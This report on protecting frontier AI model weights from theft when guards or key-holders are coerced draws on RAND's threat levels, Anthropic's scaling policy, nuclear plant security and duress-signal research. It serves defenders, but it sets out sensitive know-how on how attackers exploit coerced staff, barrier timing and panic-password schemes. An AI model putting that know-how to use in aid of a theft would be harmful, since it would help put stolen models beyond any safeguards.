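# Protecting AI model weights when guards and key-holders are coerced

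## What weights are and how a threatened person could give them up

The AI model behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stored in files. Anyone who gets a copy of these files can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's filters and monitoring.

Developers protect the weights with encryption, access rules and locked buildings, but each of these depends on a person at some point. A guard decides who comes through the door, an engineer holds a credential, and a manager approves requests. In this report, a key-holder is anyone whose credential, approval or knowledge a thief would need to reach or move the weights. Coercion means making a guard or key-holder act by threatening them, their family, their freedom or their reputation. Someone facing a credible threat may well comply, and it would be hard to blame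 them, so the problem is how to protect the weights even after that happens.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the fullest public account of how someone might steal weights. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 routes to theft. Most are technical, but a handful involve putting people under pressure through extortion, armed break-in, leverage over the company itself or, in the most extreme case, military takeover.

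### Copies, and why a theft is final

The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, take up terabytes. Stealing them spares a thief the cost of training, for which RAND cited figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the layout of the network, but may be able to work it out from the files.

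A model's weights rarely exist in just one copy. During training, a cluster of processors holds the weights and saves snapshots called checkpoints. Researchers load the trained model to adjust it further, and staff use it inside the company. Inference servers, the machines that answer the public's queries, also hold the weights and have to stay online. Some customers run a model on their own premises, where another organisation's guards and key-holders protect the files. Other copies survive in backups, forgotten checkpoints, and temporary files that researchers never deleted. RAND treats these extra copies as a separate route to theft, since a thief who finds a weakly protected one can avoid the defences around the rest.

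Each copy of the weights also matters because the people with access to it can be coerced. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A coercer could usefully threaten anyone with authorised access, as well as guards and the staff who maintain the machines.

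Stealing weights means copying them, so the originals stay in place and the developer may not notice the theft. A company cannot cancel a stolen model the way it can cancel a stolen password, because the thief can run the model on any machine and copy it again. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their day, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A developer therefore cannot let the thief leave and rely on the police to recover the weights, as the owners of much other property sensibly can.

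### What a threatened person can supply

Nobody can recite a frontier model's weights, which separates them from most secrets that people have extracted by threats. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes how research know-how can leak through a brief conversation. To get the weights, a coercer has to make somebody do something to a door or a machine, which could be designed to block the attempt.

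The most obvious demand is for entry. A guard can open a gate, and a technician can bring a stranger in as a visitor. Encryption does not always protect against such an intruder. RAND argues that, in most cases, someone with physical access can tamper with equipment so that it leaks secrets the next time a legitimate user logs in.

A key-holder can also hand over a password, a security key, or a session they have logged in to. At many companies, a research account might give direct access to the weight files, while at others it only lets the user run the model through an interface that offers no way to copy it.

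Some systems also require approval. Under multi-party authorisation, several key-holders must consent to an action, so someone coercing the person at the keyboard still needs a second or third person to approve. An approver can do this from home and may know only what is written in the request.

A threatened person could also hand over a laptop, phone or storage drive, which may hold a copy of the weights or a means of access to them. People carry these devices to places with no guards. RAND gives the example of Sidd Bikkannavar, an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. US border officers detained him on his return from Chile and pressured him into letting them search his NASA phone. They used no violence, and they had legal authority, or at least appeared to.

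Silence is easy to overlook. A guard can fail to raise the alarm; an analyst who reviews access logs can let a strange entry pass. It asks less of the victim than any positive act, and afterwards it looks like a mistake. It is also worth a good deal to a thief of large files. Over a network connection of one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to move, and over one a tenth as fast it takes most of a day. For all that time somebody has to go on not noticing. (A thief who carries off the storage itself does not have this problem.)

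### How the pressure reaches them

RAND defines an armed break-in as a variation on direct physical access to the machines, carried out covertly or openly by agents with better training and a broader set of tools, "including drugging security personnel and using violence if necessary". RAND considers it costly and risky for whoever orders it, because events can escalate quickly and trained agents are easier to trace to a sponsor. Its one example is a break-in at a Chicago data facility, the fourth there in two years, in which attackers incapacitated the guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. The case shows that guards at data centres do get attacked, but it is little guide to how a raid for weights would go, because those thieves wanted hardware.

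When someone threatens a key-holder's family elsewhere, guards at the site have no attacker to resist. The key-holder arrives at the usual time with a valid badge and passes every check, because they are who they claim to be. Criminals have used this method against bank staff, in what police call tiger kidnapping. RAND also cites an accusation that Russia made Ukrainian intelligence officers spy for it by threatening to kill their families.

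Blackmail is slower, and relies on a secret that the coercer has either found or created. RAND describes how a coercer can create one by persuading an employee to do a small improper favour, such as copying a file, then revealing that it was a grave offence and threatening to report them unless they keep helping. The coercer can lie about who they are and what they want, so the victim may never learn which state or gang they are serving. Unlike a hostage's parent, who wants rescue if it is safe to ask for it, a blackmailed employee may fear discovery by the employer more than anything else, and so have little use for a covert alarm button.

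Legal orders are the hardest kind of coercion to fit into ordinary security thinking, because refusing is an offence punishable by prison and calling the police does not help. The order may also target the company rather than an employee. RAND lists access that an organisation's own leaders approve, and its example is the FBI's former Carnivore wiretap system, which ran under court authorisation. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that organisations will find their weights much harder to secure if their own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

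### RAND's attackers, levels and scores

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5) to specify how much protection is enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same classes in 2026. The last column below shows how feasible the 2024 experts rated extortion, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Class | People, time and budget for one operation | Matching level | Extortion score |
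|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | 1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | 1 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3 | 4 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover | SL4 | 4 |
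| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | 5 |

A system at a given level should stop most attackers in the matching class, though the definitions are more tentative at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one "could plausibly" claim that an SL5 system would thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system.

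A score represents the rough probability that a single operation by the most capable attackers in the class would succeed, allowing for whether they would be willing to go ahead given the cost and risk. An operation succeeds if the extortion directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if more steps remain. RAND treats a 1 as likely infeasible and anything higher as a threat that the matching security level has to address. It adds that many attempts raise the overall odds. If each attempt succeeded with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least one of *n* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so five attempts at 30 per cent each give about 83 per cent. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, since a company that catches one attempt will be watching for the next.

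The jump from 1 to 4 between the second and third classes most likely reflects how much more than a threat it takes to get the weights. RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them. But a lone hacker with $10,000 would also have to learn who the key-holders are, what to demand of them, and what to do with the result, and accept the risk of a violent crime. A syndicate has people to handle each of those tasks.

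The baseline matters more than the exact figures. RAND asked its experts to imagine an average technology company at SL1, with multifactor login, basic access control and whatever physical security its cloud provider offers. RAND doesn't list multi-party authorisation or a programme against insider threats until SL3. The 4s and 5s therefore apply to a company that has done almost nothing specific to withstand extortion, and they don't show how far they would fall with better controls. Each score is a rounded central estimate of expert opinion, not a measurement. Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 routes, and the routes that involve people were among those where opinions varied most. RAND's examples of extortion come from espionage and state repression, and none comes from an AI company.

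RAND's list of defences seems to introduce protection for people at a higher security level than its scores imply. RAND's rule is to place a measure at the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack in question, which for extortion means SL3. Controls on what an insider can do to the weights begin at SL3, but protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material appears only at SL5. A company that followed the list up to SL4 would therefore have done a lot to limit what a threatened engineer could release, but might have done nothing to prevent the threat.

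Later work is consistent with these figures, though it does not revise them. At a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025, experts ranked attacks through people as the highest-priority threat to AI companies' research know-how. However, much of their concern was about staff revealing information accidentally in conversation rather than under threat.

### What Anthropic plans to withstand

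Developers of frontier models publish policies on which attackers they intend to stop. One example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to maintain or improve the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic introduced these protections with Claude Opus 4 to make misuse harder and to protect the weights from theft, as described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

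Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the test for ASL-3 is whether a model is "highly protected against non-state attackers" who try to steal the weights. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state has compromised. Before that version, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic does not distinguish insiders who act under threat from those who act willingly, so readers have to infer from its categories where coerced insiders belong. An engineer whose family a foreign intelligence service has threatened is, on any ordinary reading, a state-compromised insider and therefore out of scope. A junior employee threatened by a gang is probably in scope. It is hard to say whether a senior engineer who knows the systems well would be in scope if the same gang threatened them.

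Anthropic gave two reasons for the exclusion. The weapons risk that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and the company thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, than from theft. It also said that too few employees would be able to steal a model to change the risk much. This second argument is weaker against coercion than against treachery. A small pool of capable employees is less likely to include a traitor, but a coercer supplies the motive and needs only one person from the pool, and a small pool shortens the list of targets.

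Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. For AI that could take over the work of large research teams, Anthropic calls for security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, and for a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could do little to bring about a catastrophe. The controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. A control that holds against a malicious chief executive would also hold against a frightened one, so the recommendations implicitly cover coercion. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to them on its own. Its plan for that stage includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. This may reveal a coerced act without preventing it.

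A company's controls can also help against threats that it does not promise to withstand. In October 2024 Anthropic described the controls it planned for ASL-3, and called the description non-binding. They included multi-party authorisation for access to the weights, temporary rather than standing permissions, and regular sweeps of its premises for intruders. The first two would hinder someone who was threatening one engineer, whether or not the standard covers that engineer.

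### Five views and what divides them

There are roughly five views on what should protect the weights when a guard or key-holder gives in. Some people want armed guards whose employers expect them to resist. Others want staff to comply and send a duress signal, a covert sign that they are acting under threat. A third option is to split authority among several people, so that one frightened person cannot release anything alone. A fourth, more radical proposal is hardware that nobody on site can override. The fifth view is that no site can hold out against a determined state. A few of the experts RAND interviewed came close to this view, doubting that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The disagreement is over how guards and key-holders behave under threat, whom a coercer could still force to change the rules, and whether the controls make threatened people safer or put them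 in greater danger.

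## The case for armed guards who are expected to resist

Operators of US nuclear power plants employ armed teams to stop a military-style assault. People who want AI developers to do the same can cite decades of practice, most of it by private companies.

Supporters of armed guards argue that because a theft of weights cannot be undone, somebody on site has to be willing to refuse an attacker's demands. They want the employer to prepare for this long before a crisis by choosing suitable people, training them, and giving them weapons and legal backing. A lone receptionist held at gunpoint has a few seconds to decide what to do, whereas a trained team has already rehearsed the decision, and most of its members will be behind cover when the alarm goes off.

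Armed guards also make an attack harder to prepare in secret. Two people with a knife can intimidate a night guard, but overpowering ten armed responders takes a larger group with heavier weapons. RAND already considers a violent break-in costly and risky for whoever orders it, and guards who shoot back would make it more so. Deterring an attack may well be more valuable than being able to fight one off. However, armed guards at the site do very little against someone who threatens an engineer's children across town.

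### The attackers that nuclear guards prepare for

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites in the US, gives them a design basis threat, a written description of the attackers they must be able to defeat. The public version, in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the online federal regulations (eCFR), describes dedicated attackers with military skills, "willing to kill or be killed", who may come through several entrances at once. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and may have vehicle bombs.

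The attackers also have help from an insider, which may be passive, such as supplying information, or active, such as disabling alarms, letting them in or joining the assault. The regulation does not specify the insider's motive. A site that can cope with a traitor who switches off an alarm can also cope with a loyal employee who does it to save their own life.

One version of the threat covers sabotage, and a nearly identical one covers the theft of material that could be used in a weapon. The theft version is the closer parallel to stealing weights. Both are far more demanding than they used to be. In the 1990s, according to Nuclear Engineering International, plants had to prepare for three attackers and one passive insider, and the conventional wisdom was that terrorists were unwilling to die. The NRC increased the assumed number of attackers after the 11 September 2001 attacks and does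 not publish the current number.

A design basis threat also limits a company's responsibility. Federal rules do not require US nuclear power plants to defend themselves against an attack by an enemy state, and leave that defense to the government. A developer that copied the nuclear model exactly would therefore prepare for a weaker opponent than the one SL5 is meant to stop.

The current rules for nuclear power plants, in the eCFR, require at least ten armed responders inside the protected area at all times, with no other duties that could interfere with their response. They also require two alarm stations, staffed around the clock, that no single act can disable together. An operator in one station cannot switch off a sensor or release a controlled door without the knowledge and agreement of the operator in the other. The rules therefore do not depend only on staff being brave enough to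 resist, because an attacker who threatens one operator still has to deal with the other.

### Choosing reliable people

The US military screens the people who guard, handle or control its nuclear weapons through the Personnel Reliability Program. Before someone starts work, officials review their background, medical history and service record, and a certifying official interviews them. The evaluation continues as long as they hold the post. Supervisors and colleagues must report worrying changes, such as heavy drinking, money trouble or signs of mental distress, and a commander can remove the person from duty temporarily or permanently.

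A blackmailer could also exploit many of these problems, so the programme should make some kinds of coercion harder. But it could also make blackmail easier, because someone who expects to lose their post for admitting to a debt or an affair has a reason to hide it, and hiding it gives a blackmailer more leverage. A clean record is also weak evidence of what a person will do at gunpoint.

Civilian plants have a milder version, with background checks, drug tests and observation of behaviour at work. *Modernizing Security Requirements*, a set of changes the NRC proposed in June 2026, would stop requiring plants to re-check employees' credit histories, on the grounds that repeat checks add little to criminal-record updates and colleagues' observations. It would also drop the annual supervisory review for employees whose supervisors see them often enough to form a reasonable opinion. These changes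 may be sensible for finding dishonest employees, but it is less clear that they are sensible for finding employees who could be blackmailed, because a debt that someone ran up after being hired would not appear in a criminal record.

### Delay against response time

However brave the guards are, they have to get there in time. Physical protection rests on a simple sum: once an alarm has detected the intruders, the barriers still ahead of them must hold them up for longer than the responders take to arrive. If the barriers left after detection take *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ seconds to get through, and the response takes *R* seconds, the site holds only if

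*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ > *R*.

The response time includes everything from the alarm onwards, such as checking that it is real, calling the responders and getting them into position. Delaying intruders before they are detected doesn't help the responders, because nobody has called them yet. A massive outer wall with no sensor on it therefore slows the intruders without giving the responders any more time to stop them.

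Suppose a site has three barriers, which take 60, 90 and 240 seconds to defeat, and a sensor that detects intruders as they start on the first. The barriers delay the intruders for 390 seconds in total, so responders who need 300 seconds arrive with 90 seconds to spare. But if the intruders threaten a guard into opening the last two barriers, the delay falls to 60 seconds and the responders arrive four minutes late.

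| What happens | Delay left after the alarm | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every barrier holds and the alarm sounds at the first | 390 seconds | 300 seconds | Responders are 90 seconds early |
| Every barrier holds, but the alarm sounds only at the third | 240 seconds | 300 seconds | Responders are 60 seconds late |
| The alarm sounds at the first, but a guard opens the last two | 60 seconds | 300 seconds | Responders are 240 seconds late |

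A guard who never touches a door can still lose the site by keeping quiet. The margin in this example is 90 seconds, so a guard watching the screens who waits longer than that to report the intruders uses all of it. The two alarm stations at a nuclear plant reduce this risk because, if both see the same alarm, one frightened operator cannot delay the response alone.

The sum also suggests that guards who might face an attacker should not be able to open the inner doors, which account for most of the delay. The responders should wait elsewhere, out of the attackers' reach. A delay that no guard can shorten, such as a physical limit on how fast data can leave the building, would help even more.

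Security engineers often estimate a site's effectiveness by multiplying the probability that responders arrive in time to interrupt an attack by the probability that they then defeat it. If those are 95 and 90 per cent, the defence works about 86 per cent of the time. Coercion adds a third factor, the probability that the guards fight at all. If that were 50 per cent, the defence would work about 43 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, but because the probabilities are multiplied, the guards' willingness to fight matters as much as their speed or marksmanship.

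### What force-on-force exercises have found

The NRC stages mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, on a three-year cycle to test whether guards can defeat attackers. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the 2025 exercises. Inspectors first walk around the site, look at where the defenders are, and play out attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios that target the site's weak points, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. At a power plant, a mock attacking team tries to reach enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool, while the guards try to stop it. Electronic gear simulates the gunfire and explosives, and a separate shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

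In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 of these inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel facility, which included 33 exercises. It graded 30 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It cancelled another three, two because of bad weather and one because government funding had lapsed. From 2018 to 2025 it graded eight exercises ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

Results used to be much worse. By 1998, the mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Edwin Lyman works on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. He agrees that performance has improved significantly since 1998, but says about 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail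 each year. That is roughly consistent with the NRC's count in most years, though the NRC recorded no failures in 2020 or 2024.

This improvement is the best evidence that private guards can learn to beat a capable attacking force. It applies only partly to AI, because a nuclear saboteur has a harder job than someone stealing weights. To cause a meltdown, attackers usually have to disable several pieces of equipment. If they destroy some of these in an exercise but the guards save the rest, the core survives and the NRC grades the exercise as marginal. A thief who gets out with one complete copy of the weights has succeeded, even if the guards protect every other copy.

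The exercises also test skill rather than willingness to die. Defenders are "killed" only by laser beams, and nobody is holding their families hostage. The NRC fairly calls these exercises the most realistic evaluation short of an actual attack, but they leave out the danger to guards and their families, which matters most for coercion. Practice might still help, since people who have drilled a response many times may carry it out before fear takes over, but we can't tell from a score of 30 out of 33 whether it does.

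Independent tests will soon be scarcer. According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the NRC's commissioners decided that, after the cycle ending in 2028, the agency will only observe a single exercise that each plant runs for itself. They also approved a new way of describing the results that focuses on learning and correcting weaknesses. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that staff thought labels such as "effective" and "ineffective" encouraged a win-or-lose mentality. Lyman objects that a plant testing itself has too many opportunities to tilt the exercise in its own favour. That seems right, at least for anyone who wants to use the results as evidence. A plant could learn a great deal from an exercise it designed, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a good result came from a strong force or an easy test.

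Guards may also get less practice. The NRC's June 2026 proposal would cut the required tactical drills from four a year to two, and have each guard take part in a force-on-force exercise once every three years instead of every year. Each plant would still run at least one full exercise a year. The NRC argues that the plants have mature training programmes, and that full exercises use more resources than any other part of the training.

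### What is proposed for AI sites

RAND's measures for SL5 include multiple armed guards. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier AI companies, has a more detailed proposal and wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), would place every system with access to the weights in a "Red Zone", a sealed area with alarms on its entrances and motion sensors inside. People would enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Only staff with the highest level of vetting could enter unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

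The draft also sets a time limit for answering an alarm of 5 minutes for open storage and 15 minutes for closed storage, both taken from US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Closed storage means staff lock the material in approved containers whenever the room is empty, while open storage lets them leave it out. Staff cannot lock away servers that run a model day and night, so the 5-minute limit seems to apply to most of a data centre.

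A five-minute response is the 300 seconds used in the example above, so responders would reach the site with 390 seconds of barriers in time if nobody opened a door. With a 15-minute response, they would arrive eight and a half minutes too late, even if every guard behaved perfectly. A response time is therefore of little use unless the developer also states how much delay the barriers provide after detection. The requirement also doesn't specify how many people must respond or whether they must be able to fight. Much of the intelligence rulebook covers solid walls, soundproofing and stopping electronic signals from leaking out, which suggests that it was written more to stop spies than armed raiders.

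Cost is a more practical objection. Keeping ten responders on duty around the clock takes 1,680 hours a week, or 42 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave, sickness or training. A company might well accept that for one site, but a popular AI model may run in many data centres at once. By comparison, the NRC oversees only two fuel facilities that handle large quantities of weapons-usable material. Armed resistance makes most sense if the developer first reduces the number of places that hold the weights.

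Nobody outside the company might check the result, either. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its facilities, and the draft lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the Washington think tank American Security Project, points out that no federal rule requires background checks or security clearances for people with access to AI data centres, and calls for federal minimum standards of physical security. Until those exist, a developer that wanted a nuclear-style force would have to write its own design basis threat, screen its own guards and assess its own exercises.

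### What private guards may lawfully do

Guards also need legal authority to use force, and even nuclear guards have no general permission to kill to protect a site. Federal rules define a nuclear guard as uniformed and armed with a firearm, according to FindLaw, a legal reference site. The eCFR requires plants to train armed staff to counter the force used against them. This includes using deadly force when they reasonably believe it is necessary to defend themselves or others, or when state or federal law otherwise allows it.

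Federal law has gone further for a few assets. Section 161A of the Atomic Energy Act, added by the Energy Policy Act of 2005, lets the NRC authorise guards at certain sites to carry weapons that state law would otherwise forbid (Federal Register, 2009). At nuclear weapons sites, Department of Energy rules permit protective forces to use deadly force where it reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft of a weapon. A force guarding AI weights would want this kind of authority, because it covers protecting the object itself, even when no one's life is in immediate danger.

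State law determines when an ordinary private guard in the US can carry a gun and use it. Most states require a special licence to work armed. They generally allow deadly force to prevent death or serious injury, but most do not allow it merely to protect property, though Texas does in some circumstances. If raiders come in shooting, self-defence covers most of what a guard would need to do. Once they stop threatening anyone, the guard has less legal protection. A guard who shoots an unarmed thief running for the exit with a storage drive could face a murder charge, however much the drive is worth.

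The gap is wider in the UK, where private guards on land work unarmed. In England and Wales they can use reasonable force to prevent a crime, as any member of the public can, but their security licence gives them no police powers. A British AI company could not simply hire armed guards like those at an American power plant.

Many employers ask guards to do even less than the law allows. Under a policy of "observe and report", guards watch, call the police and keep out of physical confrontations. This protects the guards from injury and the company from lawsuits, and it suits a warehouse or shopping centre, where the goods can be replaced. The guards still help to detect intruders, but the response time becomes the time the police take to arrive. If the police took ten minutes, the site in the example would fail by three and a half minutes, even with all its doors shut. Company policy may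 restrain guards even at nuclear sites, where contingency plans must discuss the company policies and laws that govern a response. FindLaw's copy of the rule gives the use of deadly force as an example.

US regulators are now considering more reliance on the police at nuclear plants too. The June 2026 proposal would remove the minimum of ten armed responders and let operators rely partly on police or other outside forces, or wholly on them with the commissioners' prior approval. The NRC (2026) argued that its existing rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past" and that sites should be free to use newer methods. It would still expect each plant to show that it could defeat the design basis threat. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, Lyman replies that local police have other priorities, may arrive late, and lack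 the training and resources to deal with modern terrorists. Delay would matter at least as much at a data centre, where thieves may need only a few minutes to pull out the drives.

### Posting a government force

Supporters of armed resistance would address most of these legal problems by having the state post its own officers. The UK already does this at civilian nuclear sites. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary is an armed force with full police powers, and the companies that run the sites pay for it. The Energy Act 2023 allows the force, with ministers' consent, to work outside the nuclear industry, so Parliament might not have to create a new one to guard a British AI data centre.

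Lyman describes how, after the attacks of 2001, two campaigners asked the NRC's chairman to request National Guard troops for US nuclear plants because they thought the existing guard forces were too small. They received what Lyman calls a non-answer, but several state governors sent troops to plants on their own authority.

Government officers would have clearer powers and better weapons than private guards. An attack on them would also be an attack on the state, which might do more to deter a foreign government. They would still have to be close enough to arrive before attackers got through the barriers. And because they would answer to their own government, they would not protect the weights from coercion by that government.

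A company might need the government's help even to choose its guards. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five tiers of vetting as the closest a private scheme can feasibly come to a government clearance, and they leave open whether any private scheme would be good enough for SL5.

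## The case for complying and signalling for help

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, told federal investigators in 2009 that "the safest course of action is for a customer to comply" with a robber. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) includes the remark in its study of ways for people to call for help during a robbery at a cash machine.

Some people would advise guards and key-holders to obey a coercer and secretly signal for help. Staff then need no unusual courage or skill with weapons, and their employer isn't asking them to risk their lives to protect the weights. They can also signal from home or a car, so this approach might help an engineer whose family is being held hostage, while armed guards at the site could not.

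Compliance costs a bank very little, though. Wells Fargo does not hold its debit card customers liable for unauthorised withdrawals, and its cameras may help the police find the thief later. A developer cannot get stolen weights back, so a signal is useful only if it brings a response in time to stop the copy from leaving.

### Four ways to signal

A duress signal has to reach the right people without the attacker noticing. The four common designs differ in what the person under threat has to do.

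| Design | What the person does | What the attacker sees | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent button | Presses a hidden button or foot switch | Nothing, if the movement looks natural | Responders get an alert, and nothing changes on site |
| Duress PIN | Types a special PIN in place of the usual one | A normal login, or a door opening | Responders get an alert, and the system gives full access, limited access or a decoy |
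| Code word | Works an agreed phrase into a routine call | An ordinary conversation | A colleague finishes the call normally, then raises the alarm or blocks a request |
| Missed check-in | Fails to report at the agreed time | Nothing, unless they know the schedule | After the deadline, responders get an alert and the system can suspend the person's access |

An alarm button only works if someone can reach it unobserved. The cash-machine buttons that the Federal Trade Commission examined were in plain view and connected the customer to an emergency dispatcher, whose voice came out of the machine. The manufacturer advised customers not to press the buttons until the robber had left. A button hidden under a guard's desk is better, but it is no use once an attacker has moved the guard away.

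A duress PIN needs no extra movement, because the attacker is already demanding a PIN. The best-known version is the usual PIN backwards, so 1234 becomes 4321. This fails for PINs such as 2222 or 4334, which read the same both ways. Joseph Zingher, who patented a reverse-PIN system in 1998, solved this by turning 2222 into 3333 and 4334 into 3443, but customers with such PINs then have to remember a different rule. A rival design adds one digit after the normal PIN to show whether the customer is under threat. This is easier to remember but adds a step to every ordinary withdrawal.

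Code words suit a key-holder who approves requests by phone from home. They depend on the colleague at the other end recognising a phrase they may never have heard used in a real emergency, and carrying on without a pause or change of tone.

A missed check-in is the only one of these signals that a person can send while tied up or unconscious, but it delays the alarm. If a guard reports every 30 minutes with 5 minutes' grace, and attackers arrive at a random moment, the alarm sounds after 20 minutes on average and 35 at worst. In 35 minutes, a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry about 260 gigabytes. Attackers who know the schedule can also force the guard to report on time, so the check-in needs its own duress word.

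### When the attacker knows about the signal

In *Panic Passwords* (2008), Clark and Hengartner analysed the use of duress PINs and passwords against a well-informed attacker. They assume the attacker knows how the scheme works, though not the victim's actual passwords, and can watch what the victim types. The attacker can also make the victim log in repeatedly with different passwords in an order the attacker chooses, for instance by having the victim write down every password they know and picking one at random.

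The usual scheme gives each person one real password and one panic password. Whether it works depends on what the attacker needs. In Clark and Hengartner's first example, an employee is forced to switch off an office alarm, and the attacker must prevent a silent alarm because he cannot get away before help arrives. Demanding a second password would not help him, because one of the two is bound to raise the alarm. His best option is to pick one of the two at random, which works half the time. If the employee had *k* panic passwords and one real one, a random pick would avoid the alarm with probability 1/(*k* + 1), or one in five with four panic passwords.

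The scheme fails if the attacker can tolerate an alarm and needs only one genuine success. In the second example, a cash machine pays out marked notes if the victim enters a panic PIN. The robber makes the victim withdraw money twice, with a different PIN each time, and leaves with at least some clean notes.

A theft of weights could fit either example. Raiders who need an hour inside a data centre have to prevent the alarm. A kidnapper who makes an engineer send the files from home needs only one real copy, and may not mind an alarm that sounds after the transfer.

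To counter repeated attempts, Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever someone enters two different valid passwords within a set period. The order doesn't matter, so the lock doesn't reveal which password was real. If only the panic password caused a lock, the attacker could threaten to hurt the victim if the account locks. The lock also has to last longer than the attacker can wait. But an attacker who knows that the victim recently logged in normally can infer that any password that now locks the account is a panic password.

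Locking does little against someone who can keep up the pressure for weeks, such as a blackmailer. Here, Clark and Hengartner propose giving the victim so many panic passwords that the attacker can't exhaust them. The real password is a set of five dictionary words, and any other five dictionary words signal duress. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives up to 25,000⁵ combinations, or about 73 bits. Most typing mistakes produce a non-word, which the system rejects as an ordinary error. If every wrong password signalled duress, the rule would be simpler, but each typing mistake would raise an alarm.

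All these schemes have two remaining weaknesses. First, if a key-holder can reset a password by answering questions, the attacker can demand the answers instead of the password. Clark and Hengartner see no alternative in serious cases to setting and resetting passwords in a controlled place, free from coercion. Second, the schemes depend on whoever receives the signal being trustworthy, so a duress PIN is useless if the attacker has also threatened the person watching for it.

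### What should happen after the signal

The least risky response is to alert someone without changing anything the attacker can see. Protecting the weights then depends entirely on the responders, who may be too far away to arrive in time.

A second option is to make the attacker believe the coercion worked. Clark and Hengartner consider a server that sends a coerced user to false data, and find it hard to do well. The attacker can demand another password and compare the results, so the system needs a large supply of convincing fakes. Decoy weights would face a tougher check, since a thief with enough computing power can load the model and ask it questions. A developer might fool the thief by substituting an older model, but that model would then be stolen.

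The system could also respond to a duress signal by delaying large transfers of weights, much as one patented cash machine limits the cash available when a customer picks any word except the agreed one from a list. But a delay that occurs only under duress would reveal the signal. Clark and Hengartner's rule for locks suggests making every large transfer wait, say, 24 hours, whoever requests it. A duress signal could then cancel the transfer during the wait, and the attacker would at first see only the usual delay.

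Locking or destroying data gives the strongest protection, but the attacker can usually see that it has happened. Bandie's *pam_panic* is a login module for Linux in which a panic password destroys the key slots that unlock an encrypted disk. A developer with other copies of its weights could recover from losing one disk, but the danger to the person who typed the password depends on how the attacker reacts.

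### Coercion resistance in online voting

Research on online elections gives the most precise account of how someone could safely disobey a coercer. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, call a voting scheme coercion-resistant if the attacker cannot feasibly determine whether a coerced voter obeyed. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) specifies that this must hold even if the voter wants to prove that they obeyed, so the property also hinders vote buying.

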